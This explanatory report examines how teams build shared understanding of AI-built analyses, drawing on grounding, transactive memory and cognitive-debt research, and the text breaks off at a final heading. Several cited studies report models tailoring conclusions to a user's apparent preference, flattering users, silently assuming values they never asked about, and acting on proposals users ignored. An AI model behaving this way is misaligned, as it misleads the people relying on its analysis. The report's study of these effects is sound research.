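# Shared Understanding of AI-Built Analyses: How Organisations Inspect, Challenge and Act on Them Together

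## What does it mean for a group to understand an analysis that an AI built?

An AI-built analysis is a forecast, simulation, data analysis, program, diagram or proof that people use and that an AI system has largely produced. Often the users are a team that has to make a decision based on it, such as whether to publish a result or approve a budget. How a team comes to know what it is relying on is an old question, and most of the relevant research, on conversation, teamwork and shared documents, dates from before AI systems could write an analysis.

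*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis and another oversees data collection. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools and files, writes the analysis code, and a statistician reviews the result. Suppose the code drops every sample with a missing reading. The researcher who set the hypothesis may never have opened the code. The one who oversaw data collection knows why readings go missing (a faulty sensor, perhaps) but not that the code drops those samples. The statistician can see the line that drops them but cannot tell whether the gaps are accidental. Although each of them knows something true about the analysis, the group does not know whether to believe it.

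The team has to understand the analysis, not the AI system that wrote it. People use the word "model" for both, which causes much confusion. The AI system is typically a large language model, a neural network that has learned from text to write prose and code. Researchers understand its inner workings only in part. The analysis consists of code, data, equations and charts that a person can open and check, much as an auditor can check an accountant's sums without knowing how the accountant's brain works. Even full knowledge of the network would not show whether a missing reading meant a broken sensor.

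What a group has to understand depends on what the AI built. A forecast is based on a choice of past data and an assumption that the future will resemble it in some respect. A simulation uses rules for how the parts of a system affect one another, and a data analysis involves decisions about which observations to keep and which comparison to run. Software is based on somebody's idea of what users need. Even a flawless proof starts from definitions, which may not match what people meant by the question.

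In this report, an artefact is any object the group can look at and work on, such as a notebook of code or a spreadsheet. A specification is a written statement of what an analysis or program should do and within what limits. Provenance is the traceable history of the data, steps, people and AI systems that produced a result. The rationale for a choice includes the reasons for it and the rejected alternatives. A shared record is an account, open to the whole group, of an analysis's purpose, assumptions, sources, decisions and reasons. Effective challenge is review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change.

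### What the group can do

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so it helps to define it by ability. Psychologists took this route with individuals. Lim and Klein (2006), drawing on earlier definitions, describe a mental model as organised knowledge that lets a person describe, explain and predict behaviour. Carried over to a group and an AI-built analysis, that gives three abilities, and working as a group adds one more. Between them, the members can:

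- state the assumptions (the code drops incomplete samples, and this is harmless only if the gaps are accidental);
- predict what would change if an input changed (with the dropped samples back in, the effect might shrink);
- explain why the team or the agent chose one method over another (why drop the samples when one could estimate the missing values?);
- say who can vouch for which part.

A person working alone has no need of the last ability. A group depends on it, because the answers sit in different heads.

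Lindley and colleagues hold that no participant needs a complete model of the work, as long as each understands how their own actions affect the rest of it. Members may even disagree, provided they understand the disagreement well enough to coordinate. Expert teams have always worked this way, but when people build an analysis, each part has an author who could in principle answer for it. An agent can write a part that no person has thought through, leaving nobody on the team who understands it. Such parts add to the team's cognitive debt, the gap between what it understands of its own work and what it needs to understand to use or change it.

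An agent's answers may well help the members fill a gap in their understanding, but the test still applies to the people, since they will have to defend the decision. Lindley and colleagues describe agents as "understanding" things, but they use the word only for the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, not for humanlike comprehension.

### Four theories of group knowledge

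Research on groups offers four accounts of how knowledge can belong to more than one person. They overlap, and writers often run them together.

The idea of common ground comes from the psychology of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Knowledge is mutual when each person has it and knows that the other has it too. Grounding, the process of establishing common ground, has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan confirms, and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's analysis, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until that point, although he had already spoken it.

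How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on what people are doing. The standard is understanding "sufficient for current purposes", and partners can set it differently. A five-year-old may think he has grasped the rules of a game while his father seriously doubts it and keeps testing him. Similarly, in a review meeting, one member may want the headline number while another wants to know how the code treats incomplete samples. Both may leave believing that the group has understood the analysis.

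The concept of shared mental models comes from the study of expert teams. Lim and Klein trace it to 1990 work by Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse, and the usual reference is their 1993 chapter, *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. The claim is that teams coordinate better when their members have compatible understandings of the task and of one another. In Bisbey et al.'s example of a surgical team, nurses and physicians have different expertise, but a shared mental model helps them anticipate each other's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises.

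Researchers usually divide a shared mental model into a task model and a team model. In *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) describe the task model as covering equipment, procedures and strategies, and the team model as covering roles, communication channels and members' skills. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) provides experimental evidence that both matter. In that study, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student compared concepts pair by pair, and an algorithm measured how closely the two teammates' answers matched. Closer matches, on both the task and the team, were associated with better teamwork and better performance afterwards. This is a correlation from pairs of students doing one fast task together, a setting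 quite different from that of a team that spends months on an analysis and whose members all do different jobs.

Transactive memory concerns who knows what. Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s, and *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) is the standard early statement of it. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of a blackout, in which one partner may not know where the candles are but can find them by asking the other. Each partner knows roughly what the other knows in detail, so the pair can remember more than either could alone.

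The same paper reports an experiment with 59 dating couples, in which some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. The pairs studied 64 sentences on topics such as food, history and television, without discussing them, and later wrote down separately what they could recall. When nobody assigned topics, real couples remembered 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers 27.6. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the strangers reached 30.1 and the couples fell to 23.8. Wegner and colleagues think the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and the imposed one interfered with it. They acknowledge that the couples' initial advantage was not particularly robust; the reversal was statistically stronger. A team that rearranges its roles around a new agent might disrupt itself in the same way, though recalling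 sentences is a very different task from vouching for code.

According to the theory, people fill in their directories partly from signs of access. They assume that whoever got some information first, spent longest with it or saw it most recently knows about it. In a team with an agent, all of these signs point to the person who gave the agent its instructions. Colleagues will naturally take their questions to that person, who may not have read the code either.

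Boundary objects, the last of the four, are things outside anyone's head. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where amateur collectors, trappers, professional biologists and university administrators built a collection together. These groups wanted different things from the collection, but they could work together because they shared objects that were flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same object. Maps of California are the clearest example. The collectors' maps showed campsites, trails and good places to collect, while the biologists' maps filled the same outline of the state with shaded ecological zones.

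Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus, which is encouraging when biologists and statisticians have to work from one simulation. *When Visuals Are Boundary Objects in System Dynamics Work* (Black, 2013) applies the idea to the diagrams and simulations that groups build together. The conclusion is less encouraging when a group needs to test an analysis. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, gave his collectors a standard form and precise instructions for recording each animal. They could follow these perfectly without any view on whether his theories about the distribution of species were right, and the system worked partly because they did not need one. A good boundary object can therefore keep a project moving even if most of its members could not say what would make the result wrong.

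The incomplete samples show how common ground, shared mental models, transactive memory and boundary objects differ. The members have common ground if they have discussed the dropped samples and each knows that the others know about them. With a shared mental model, they may not need that discussion, because the person gathering data expects the code to drop the affected samples and the statistician to care, and so reports a sensor fault at once. Transactive memory lets the statistician take a question about the sensor straight to the right colleague. A table of excluded samples serves as a boundary object if one person can use it as a list of faults to repair and another can use it to check for bias.

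The theories also differ on whether a group benefits more from members knowing the same things, as in shared mental models, or different things, as in transactive memory. For an AI-built analysis, the sensible compromise is probably for everyone to understand the purpose, the main assumptions and who is responsible for what, and to leave the detail to specialists.

### Why the same file is not enough

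Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use software to work together, have doubted for decades that a group can gain common knowledge of an analysis just by putting everything in a folder that all of them can open. In *Constructing Common Information Spaces* (1997), Bannon and Bødker argued that holding information in common takes work from both the person who adds an item, who has to package it for readers they may never meet, and the person who opens it, who has to work out what it meant in its original context.

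Their best example is a records system at the Danish labour inspectorate. Inspectors logged their visits to work sites and their letters to companies, and a colleague might take up the same case years later. But Danish law gave citizens access to public authorities' electronic files, so inspectors entered only what they were willing to let outsiders see and left out internal notes they had wanted to keep with the case. The next inspector could look up which demands the office had sent to a company, but not the working notes behind them.

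An airline operations room is at the other extreme. Staff there sit together, watch the same screens and read information out loud, so a brief remark is enough for them to understand one another. Most teams fall somewhere in between and need somebody to explain what the information means. At one software company that Bannon and Bødker describe, projects shared a library of 50 to 60 pieces of reusable code. This depended on one employee who knew the library well and listed the parts each project needed.

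A shared file falls short under each of the four theories, for a different reason each time. People can reread and revise it, advantages over speech that Clark and Brennan also attribute to email and letters. But the writer gets none of the nods and questions that show listeners have understood, so a file alone does not produce common ground. It does not align mental models either, because two people can read the same specification and expect different things of it. Lindley and colleagues found this in a machine-learning research team whose members believed they shared an objective but had subtly different ideas of priorities and success. Transactive memory suffers when the file does not show who can answer for what. In a scientific team that Lindley and colleagues also followed, shared code and analyses rarely made clear who needed to verify which part. A notebook that only the programmer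 can understand is not a boundary object, even if many people have permission to open it. Even a file that everyone has understood is subject to drift, the growing mismatch between a record, the work it describes and members' readings of both.

Sometimes people only need access to information. Bannon and Bødker point out that hardly anyone at a railway station cares who drew up the timetable, because travellers trust the organisation to have given the job to someone competent. People may come to use many AI-built analyses in the same way. But the comparison fails when readers have to weigh or alter a judgement. In a study that Bannon and Bødker cite, physicians gave a medical opinion more or less weight depending on whose it was.

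Lindley and colleagues followed a scientific team between March and June 2026, in a study of only four participants that they offer as an illustration, not a test. The team shared more of its material than most. Its repository held slides, notes, specifications, data definitions and earlier work for both people and agents, and it helped members who were rarely in one place keep track of the work. Before any analysis began, the team also had its agent ask members structured questions, one at a time. One question drew three different answers from three people. In sessions like that one, the members debated the options around the agent's screen until they agreed, but part of their discussion never reached the specification.

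## Why do many private conversations with an AI not add up to a shared understanding?

Because its members had gathered around a single agent session, the scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed discovered that it had three different answers to one question. If each member had consulted the agent alone, the three answers would have gone into separate chats, and the team might never have compared them.

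An invented example shows what that can cost. A company has 10,000 subscribers who each pay £50 a month, and it uses an agent to forecast revenue. The head of finance, who is preparing the budget, gives the agent last year's accounts, and its forecast uses a monthly churn of 2% (churn is the share of subscribers who leave). The head of sales opens another chat and pastes in last quarter's cancellations. That forecast uses 3%. If nobody new signs up, the subscribers left after 12 months are:

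- in finance's chat, 10,000 × 0.98¹² ≈ 7,847;
- in the sales chat, 10,000 × 0.97¹² ≈ 6,938.

By the end of the year the difference is about £45,000 in monthly revenue, and over all twelve months it adds up to roughly £325,000 if the company bills each month after that month's departures. Both calculations are correct, and each chat may clearly show its churn rate, but someone would have to read both chats to notice the conflict, and nobody does. A colleague in customer support knows that a billing fault pushed up cancellations last quarter, and the other two would need to know this to choose between the rates.

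If eight people each chat with an AI privately, there are 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2) who may disagree without noticing. If two people had different churn rates, for example, a shared record of the rate and its source would let them see the conflict.

Even identical answers would not entirely solve the problem. If all eight people were told 2%, they would agree but still lack common ground in Clark and Brennan's sense, because none of them would know that the others had the same figure. Sales might plan on 2% while assuming that finance was using a more cautious figure. At best, each private chat establishes common ground between one person and an AI system, but not between that person and a colleague.

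### Same data, different answers

The two managers in the example supplied different material, but answers can differ even when the material is the same. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that data analyses by large language models varied between runs with identical settings. The study covered one task and one dataset, and the models wrote their code in a single attempt. Agents that can run their code, see the errors and try again might vary more or less.

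The way a user frames a task can also affect an agent's conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing political personas and had them analyse the same data on four questions. The agents systematically reached different conclusions, even when the researchers fixed in advance the quantity to estimate. On a question about immigration and welfare, the average Z statistic (the number of standard errors between a result and zero) differed by 5.7 between anti- and pro-immigration agents, but by only 0.6 between human researchers with opposing views. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, and the agents could produce many without major methodological errors.

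Managers' prompts may well show which answer they hope for, even though few managers would tell an agent to take sides. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which measured how results vary with an agent's analytical persona and the underlying AI system, cites earlier work in which models tailored their conclusions to what a researcher seemed to prefer. The differing conclusions in such studies are often all defensible, so a colleague who carefully checks one chat may find nothing wrong with it.

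Users also leave out information. If the head of sales had supplied no churn rate, the agent could have picked one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can answer confidently by silently assigning values to things it never asked about. An early assumption then affects every later turn, and the user may see it only in the final answer, if at all.

### Corrections and questions that stay private

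Suppose the head of sales hears about the billing fault and tells the agent to use 2%. That corrects her chat, but not the slides she sent round last week or any forecast a colleague has built on them. A memory feature carries the correction into her later chats, but it does little for anyone else if each person's assistant has its own memory.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a small pilot in which three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with the help of AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT. An observer sat with each team and logged what became of the AI output. Teams accepted the output unchanged in one of the 33 logged interactions and modified it in five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have evaluated those outputs privately, or the observers may have fallen behind. Still,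 if someone whose only job was to watch could not tell what had happened to an output, teammates busy with their own chats probably could not either.

Claude drafted one team's hypothesis summary, and its unexplained acronyms made it hard for other members to follow. A participant called AI a "multiplier for personal work not team work", and all three teams said they would rather have worked through the stages in sequence than in parallel. But the pilot had no comparison teams working without AI, and four people writing separate parts of a paper in 100 minutes might have lost track of one another whatever tools they used.

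Private chats can also change whom people ask, and asking colleagues is one way to keep a team's transactive memory up to date. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using large language models for work tasks reduces people's intentions to seek help from colleagues. Intentions only roughly predict behaviour, but whenever someone asks a chat about cancellations instead of asking customer support, they lose a chance to hear about the billing fault. However, *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which access to AI knowledge led team members to share more suggestions and information with one another.

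### How AI systems presume common ground

A human analyst would probably respond to the forecast request by asking which churn rate to use. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models ask for clarification, ask follow-up questions or give acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.

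The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, never asked for clarification in two of the three collections. Training on people's preferences between answers made them rarer, perhaps because people tend to prefer a reply that does the task straight away. A prompt designed to correct the problem went too far in the support conversations, raising follow-up questions to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for human supporters.

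These models are now several generations old, and in the experiment they continued other people's conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real use instead. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as models did. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

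People who played the assistant in a comparison dataset also rarely asked for clarification, doing so in only 2% of turns, so a low rate alone does not set AI systems apart. The amount of correction left to users differed more clearly. Users corrected the assistant or rephrased a request in about 23% of their turns with AI systems and about 7% with a human assistant, though the tasks were not identical. Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In one set of logs, 12% of all turns were spent repairing a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns that came straight after another repair.

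More recent systems differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. The instructions lacked something important, and the models had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, they did so about halfway through the task on average. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact percentages matter less than the range. Whether a manager is told that the churn rate is missing may depend on which AI system the manager uses.

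An agent with memory may also treat its own past suggestion as something the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four relatively small models and several memory systems. In each of 160 scenarios, the agent had once proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. In one version the user accepted the proposal, and in the other the user moved on without responding. The agent had to act in the first case and ask in the second. No combination of model and memory system got both versions right in more than 23% of pairs.

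Giving an agent more memory could make matters worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of past proposals to one set-up, it carried out 53% of ignored proposals, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped, but performance remained poor. The same problem could affect a team's forecast. If the agent once suggested a 2% churn rate and finance never discussed it, the agent might use it next quarter as the agreed figure.

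### Better proposals at Procter & Gamble

AI can still improve a team's output, as Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment published in *Organization Science* in June. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in a pair, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Participants spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Expert evaluators then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

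| Condition | Quality gain over working alone without AI, in standard deviations | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI had the highest average, but the differences from pairs without AI and from individuals with AI were not statistically significant. Among people working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones. This difference disappeared among those using AI.

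The experiment measured the quality of proposals, along with things like their length, their technical slant and how participants felt, but not whether two teammates understood a proposal in the same way. It therefore does not show that AI gave each specialist the other's point of view. A researcher can submit a proposal with a sound pricing plan and still be unable to say what would make the plan fail. The experiment also did not compare one joint AI session with two private ones, since each pair worked together in a video call where one person shared a screen.

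Some results do suggest that people understood their own submissions less well when they used AI. Participants produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, against roughly 37% for participants with AI. In many of the proposals written with AI, the AI produced more than three quarters of the sentences. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may absorb ideas less deeply when they develop them with AI, though they also mention that AI systems tend to flatter. The ideas were good enough to make up for the poorer choices. A one-day workshop between people who mostly did not know each other is a fair test of that, but the lack of understanding would matter more to a team that has to defend and update a forecast for a year.

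### When people have reasons to hold back

One remedy is to connect the private chats, so that an assistant passes on what each person knows. This works less well if people want different things from the forecast, because they will choose their words with their colleague in mind. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically, using the example of two regional managers.

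Each manager knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less, and each privately wants a stronger or milder response than headquarters does. The assistant has the company-wide forecast, which determines how big the response should be. It first gives both managers some information about the forecast. The managers then send in reports, the assistant forwards these unchanged, and each manager decides what to do.

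In symbols, a manager's local condition X is +1 or −1, and so is the preference T, with +1 for a strong response. Headquarters wants the action θhX, where θ is the company-wide state and h is how strongly the best action responds to it. The manager wants (θh + βT)X, where β is the size of the private bias. Each manager tries to minimise

(1 − γ)(own action − own target)² + γ(own action − colleague's action)²

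where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of staying in step.

If θh is always greater than β, the managers and headquarters agree on the direction and differ only on the strength. The managers can then report local facts truthfully whatever the forecast. It is harder for them to be truthful about preferences, because a colleague moves only part of the way towards what a manager claims to want. A manager with a mild preference may therefore exaggerate to pull the colleague further. When the forecast is low, exaggerating would pull the colleague too far, so the manager does better to be honest. Once the expected value of θ rises above (1 + γ)β/h, the manager does better to exaggerate, and colleagues can no longer believe what they hear about preferences.

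A precise forecast therefore helps the managers adapt but can discourage candour. Suppose h = β = 1 and γ = 0.2, so the threshold is 1.2. If the assistant reports that θ is 1.25, mild managers have a reason to exaggerate. If it reports only that θ is between about 1.10 and 1.30, the managers expect 1.2 on average and gain nothing by exaggerating. Sinchaisri and Wang prove that this partial vagueness is the firm's best policy when θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.35.

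When coordination matters more, with γ above √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the firm does best instead to disclose the whole forecast and have the managers report only facts. Managers who put this much weight on coordination accommodate each other's private aims if they learn of them, at the firm's expense. When coordination matters less, the firm's best policy can leave the managers worse off than talking directly without the forecast would. This is because they value having their aims accommodated more than the firm does, so staff might reasonably refuse to use such an assistant.

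Making the forecast vague gains the firm very little in the calculated examples where everybody agrees on direction. With γ = 0.3, full disclosure reduced the firm's loss by about 3.3% compared with direct talk without the forecast, and the best-designed vague forecast reduced it by only about another 0.07%. Timing can matter more if managers might disagree on direction. A manager who would have reported a local fact honestly can have a reason to misreport it after hearing bad news. The model assumes that people calculate perfectly and settle on whichever pattern of reporting suits the firm best, so it is better evidence about incentives than about how real managers behave. But it gives a team a good reason to collect facts before circulating the forecast.

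### What private exchanges do well

Private chats are still worth keeping because people can ask about what matters to their own work, whereas in a meeting one explanation has to serve everybody. The head of finance can ask how churn affects the accounts, and the head of sales can ask about customers. The Procter & Gamble experiment offers some support. Employees who seldom worked on new products gained about 0.32 standard deviations from AI when they worked alone, and did about as well as pairs that included someone with more experience.

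People can also ask an AI system things they would rather not ask a colleague. Asking for help at work has benefits, but it also has drawbacks, presumably including looking ignorant. A head of sales who is unsure how a 3% monthly rate compounds over a year may much prefer to find out in private, and the meeting will go better if she does.

A third advantage is that people can form a judgement before they hear anyone else's. Someone who has already written down 3% has a definite disagreement to raise when a senior colleague says 2%, but might let the 2% pass if they heard it first. Sinchaisri and Wang's result on timing supports asking first, although their managers misreport out of self-interest rather than deference. The same reasoning supports having each member of a group read an analysis independently before they review it together.

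### Working privately first, then together

A group can combine the two kinds of exchange by doing one after the other. Each member explores the forecast privately and then writes down a churn rate, the evidence for it and how sure they are. The group compares these notes, settles the differences openly and puts the decision in the shared record. Later chats start from that record instead of from each assistant's memory.

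In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) propose software along these lines. Each person has a private workspace with a partner agent that looks for gaps in their reasoning. The person decides when to submit something to the group. A second agent then works out how the submission relates to what is already in the shared space, and a third records who contributed it and on what evidence. If two hypotheses conflict, the software keeps both visible until people decide between them. The design is untested, but it has the advantage of letting people choose what to share, since they would soon stop asking awkward questions if every chat were pooled automatically.

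Having an AI system read everyone's contributions and summarise the common view is quicker, but *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) explains why this is risky for groups with a shared history. The study found that when experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long discussions, they consider the arguments along with who is speaking, that person's background, which community norms apply and how the community uses those norms in practice. A project team might similarly know that one argument comes from an important stakeholder to whom the group usually defers, which a summary of the arguments alone would miss.

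A more selective summary gives people less to read but requires them to trust it more. Cho and colleagues warn that such a summary may leave out minority views and suggest a cleaner agreement than the group reached. A summary that reported churn of "about 2.5%" would have this effect, since neither manager has evidence for that figure. Their safeguards are to link every summary to the original discussion and leave the final interpretation to people.

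Talking it through seems to help as well. Members of Lindley and colleagues' team said they left their joint sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. No team has time to do this for every assumption, so it makes sense to keep joint sessions for the ones that could change the decision. The churn rate is one of these, and a short meeting that includes the colleague from customer support might be enough to settle it.

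## What happens to a team's knowledge of its work when AI does the building?

A team can agree on a churn rate in a meeting, but six months later someone on the team will still need to know why they chose it and what depends on it. People who build a forecast by hand learn much of this as they go, and they may learn less when an agent builds it. Researchers have studied this mostly in software.

The classic account of what builders know is a 1985 essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. *Programming as Theory Building* argues that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which they carry in their heads and which the code and documents record only in part. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each piece is the way it is, and can see how best to change it to meet a new request. In one of Naur's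 examples, a group took over a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) from the people who had built it. The new group had the full code and long written discussions of the design, yet several of the extensions it proposed were patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original builders saw this at once and could suggest simple alternatives.

If Naur is right, an agent can give a team a working program without giving anyone its theory.

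### Three kinds of debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in week eight of Storey's entrepreneurship course. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They had not written the reasons down either.

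Software teams have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Storey adds two other debts:

- Technical debt is in the code.
- Cognitive debt is in people, as a gap in what the team understands.
- Intent debt is in documents and other artefacts. The goals, limits and reasons behind the system are missing or out of date.

A churn forecast could have any of these debts. If the agent typed the 2% rate into nine separate formulas, that is technical debt. If nobody can say what a higher rate would do to the budget, that is cognitive debt. If nobody wrote down that the team excluded a quarter with a billing fault, that is intent debt.

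Each debt can make the others worse. A newcomer who finds no mention of the billing fault will misunderstand the forecast. They then cannot write the missing explanation, and are more likely to make poor changes that leave the code harder to understand. Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two debts grow because it produces code faster than people can understand it. The main argument for keeping decision records is that a team can usually clean up code later but may never recover reasons that nobody recorded.

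Storey also lists signs of both kinds of debt. With cognitive debt, people avoid changing parts of the system, or get unexpected results when they do. Newcomers learn slowly because the documentation explains what the code does but not why. Team members lose track of who knows what and turn to an AI instead of one another. The "bus factor" may also be low, meaning that the team would be in trouble if one or two people left. With intent debt, the system does things its stakeholders did not think it did, people gradually forget limits such as privacy requirements, and agents produce work that is technically correct but does not serve its intended purpose.

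A team could check for most of these signs without special tools. They are not proof, though, since newcomers may learn slowly because the subject is hard, and people may avoid a piece of code because it handles payments.

### How well people know code they produced with AI

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small program alone, produced a second with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. Without having warned participants, the experimenters then planted errors in each person's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked them to find the errors. Because everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design),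 differences in skill between people affect the results less than if each had worked under only one.

| Program | Errors found | Time spent searching | Seconds per error found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants were therefore about 20% faster on self-written code than on AI-assisted code, and found about 11% more of the errors. Oertel and colleagues did not test those two differences separately for significance. They tested the time per error found, adjusting for the task, its position in the sequence and the person's experience. It was 22% lower for self-written code (p = 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1% to about 38%, so the true difference could be trivial or large. The advantage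 of AI-assisted code over unseen code was bigger, at 52%, and much more certain.

Each program was only a single method, a short block of code that does one job, such as removing the last line break from a text. The researchers used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open AI model, which they ran on their own hardware with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It always failed one of the tasks on the first attempt, so participants had to get involved when users of a current agent might not. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger system could weaken understanding further by requiring less involvement, but could also help if its code were closer to what developers expect.

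Memory probably explains some of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted ones. That advantage may fade over months, but the experiment was too short to show whether it does. Among people who used the chat, those who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find each error. One participant described stopping once the tests passed and leaving any problems for their "future self".

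An agent that edits files directly leaves people with even less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then added features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did about as well as the others, apparently because starting from better code made up for understanding it less.

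Among the agent users, weaker programmers handed in pages as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood them less. This may matter more to a team than the drop in average understanding, because colleagues judge how well someone understands a piece of work partly by its quality, and quality is a much weaker sign of understanding when the person used an agent.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete two tasks with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, then quizzed them on its concepts. According to Anthropic's summary, people who had worked with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group was not significantly faster. Average scores were 65% or higher for the three styles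 of using the assistant that involved more independent thinking, such as asking for explanations, and below 40% for the other three.

Not every experiment found a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI, although participants who let the AI steer them struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. People who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

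How people use AI therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it. But participants in these studies chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

### What developers report

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects what practitioners have written about losing track of their code. Its 76 sources date from February 2025 to September 2026 and include 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies or vendors. The researchers searched Google and individual platforms, followed up references, ran an AI-assisted search and added items they had saved. They scored each source on criteria such as evidence and objectivity, and dropped any that scored below half marks.

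Many accounts of teams describe developers who cannot explain code they have already merged into the product, and faults that take four hours to fix instead of ten minutes because nobody understands the system. They also describe work on the sensitive parts building up for the few people who still know them. One writer points out that colleagues could once assume that whoever submitted a change understood it. Another notes that when an engineer leaves, some of their knowledge survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas an AI system's context is lost when the session ends.

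These accounts are good evidence of what worries developers, but they cannot show how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which would mostly find accounts by people who believe there is a problem. The study is also not independent support for Storey's model, because Storey co-wrote it and the number of sources peaked the month after she published a widely read blog post on the subject.

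Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. This gives a rough idea of how many developers have had the experience, but shows little about how often it happens, because a single occasion would be enough for them to agree.

Latif and colleagues also found that developers understood code that they had written or that followed their team's shared conventions. Seniority made no such difference. This is encouraging because a team can agree on conventions and tell its agents to follow them, which might help its members understand code that none of them wrote.

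### What changed at one company

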